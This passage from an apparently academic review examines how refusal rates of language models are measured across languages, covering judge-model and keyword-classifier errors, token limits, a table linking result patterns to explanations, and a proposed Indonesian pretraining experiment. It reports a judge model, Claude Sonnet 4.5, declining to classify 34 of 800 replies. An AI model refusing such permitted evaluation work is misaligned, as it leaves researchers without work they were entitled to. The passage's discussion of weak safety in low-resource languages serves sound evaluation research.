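GPT-4.1 may also count too many replies as refusals. Native speakers classed 35% of the sampled replies as refusals, whereas GPT-4.1 put the average for the same five models and six languages at 66% over the full set of prompts. The sample may have contained harder prompts, but the difference seems too large for that alone to explain. The judge used by Aziz and colleagues also overcounted refusals, though it was right 92.5% of the time in a human check.

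A judge model may also refuse to classify replies. Dahir's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to classify 34 of 800. He labelled these himself, and 22 of them were in Somali, so dropping them would have affected the two languages unequally. He also checked 74 other replies and agreed with the judge on all of them, but this is less reassuring because he could see the judge's labels and most of the replies were easy to classify.

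Searching for fixed phrases causes cruder errors. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in Yoruba. It refuses 30 of them in Yoruba and answers another 20 with an English apology for not understanding. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" would count the 20 apologies as refusals and miss the 30 real ones. The classifier in Faruna's LSR benchmark could make both errors. Ning and colleagues combine keywords with a small language model, which should catch more refusals in other languages.

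Length limits can also distort comparisons between languages. Al Sahili and colleagues cut off safety replies after 768 tokens. Because many scripts need more tokens for the same content, the limit cut off more non-English answers, which could make them seem less harmful. The limit should have little effect on refusal rates, because a model usually refuses in its first few sentences.

### Combining the results

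No single test can establish genuine safety, but certain combinations of results point to particular explanations.

| Harmful prompts | Matched harmless prompts | Further result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused | Mostly answered | Holds for local wording and after harmless training | Genuine safety |
| Mostly refused | Often refused | The model can summarise both kinds of prompt | General reluctance to answer |
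| Mostly irrelevant replies | Mostly irrelevant replies | The model can't summarise the prompts | Too little command of the language |
| Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Summaries are correct and hidden states separate the pairs | The model recognises harm but doesn't act on it |
| Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Summaries are correct but hidden states don't separate the pairs | The model understands the words but doesn't recognise the harm |
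| Refused in translated wording only | Mostly answered | The same rewording has little effect in English | Refusals tied to set phrases |
| Refused, but much less after harmless training | Mostly answered | English refusals survive the same training | Refusals only weakly established in the language |

Results will often be mixed. For instance, Gemma 2 9B distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well in Somali, but 30% of its replies to harmful prompts were unclear, so it may have genuinely refused some prompts and failed to understand others.

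### An experiment to separate the stages

These tests are run on a finished model. To find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the safety data independently. They could choose a language with plenty of text, such as Indonesian, and train otherwise identical models in which it makes up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. The highest share is close to that of Chinese in Llama 2. They would replace the text they removed with English, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

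Each model would then go through the same instruction tuning and one of two kinds of safety training. One would use only English examples, and the other would replace half of them with the same number of Indonesian ones. Both would include harmless requests. Native speakers would write the matched test prompts and judge the replies. Because every model would face the same prompts, translation errors couldn't create differences between them, as they could in a comparison of Indonesian with Kamba or Igbo. The table gives the discrimination D that each view predicts in Indonesian.

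| Indonesian text | Safety data | Pretraining sets the limit | Safety carries over through shared meaning | Safety is mostly superficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | English | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| 0.001% | English and Indonesian | Near zero | Near zero or slightly higher | Near zero, as refusals of both kinds of prompt rise |
| 0.01% | English | Low | Close to the English level | Low |
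| 0.01% | English and Indonesian | Still low | Close to the English level | Low, as refusals of both kinds of prompt rise |
| 0.1% | English | Clearly higher | Close to the English level | Low |
| 0.1% | English and Indonesian | Close to the English level | Close to the English level | Higher, but falls with new wording or further training |

The models with 0.01% would be the most informative, if that is enough text for them to follow simple requests. If English safety data alone gave them a high D, shared meaning would be the best explanation. If D stayed low with either kind of safety data and rose only with more text, the pretraining view would gain support. If Indonesian safety data raised D sharply where English data did not, and the gain survived rewording and further training, it would mean that the models had enough text but too few examples of refusal in Indonesian. None of the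 three views predicts this last result in its simple form.

With 500 matched pairs, the margin of error for each model's D would be at most about 6 points. Researchers would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds and filter out Malay text, which is similar enough to Indonesian that a model could learn much of the language from it. The main drawback is cost, which would probably limit the experiment to small models, and these may behave differently from larger ones. Continuing to pretrain an existing model would be cheaper, but developers seldom disclose how much text in a given language the model has already been trained on.

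Published experiments cover only parts of this design. Shen and colleagues varied the safety data but not the amount of pretraining text in the low-resource languages they tested. Neuwinger and colleagues compared models with and without multilingual safety training, including in 16 languages that the training left out, but they started from existing models. No one seems to have controlled both the amount of pretraining text and the safety data in the same language.
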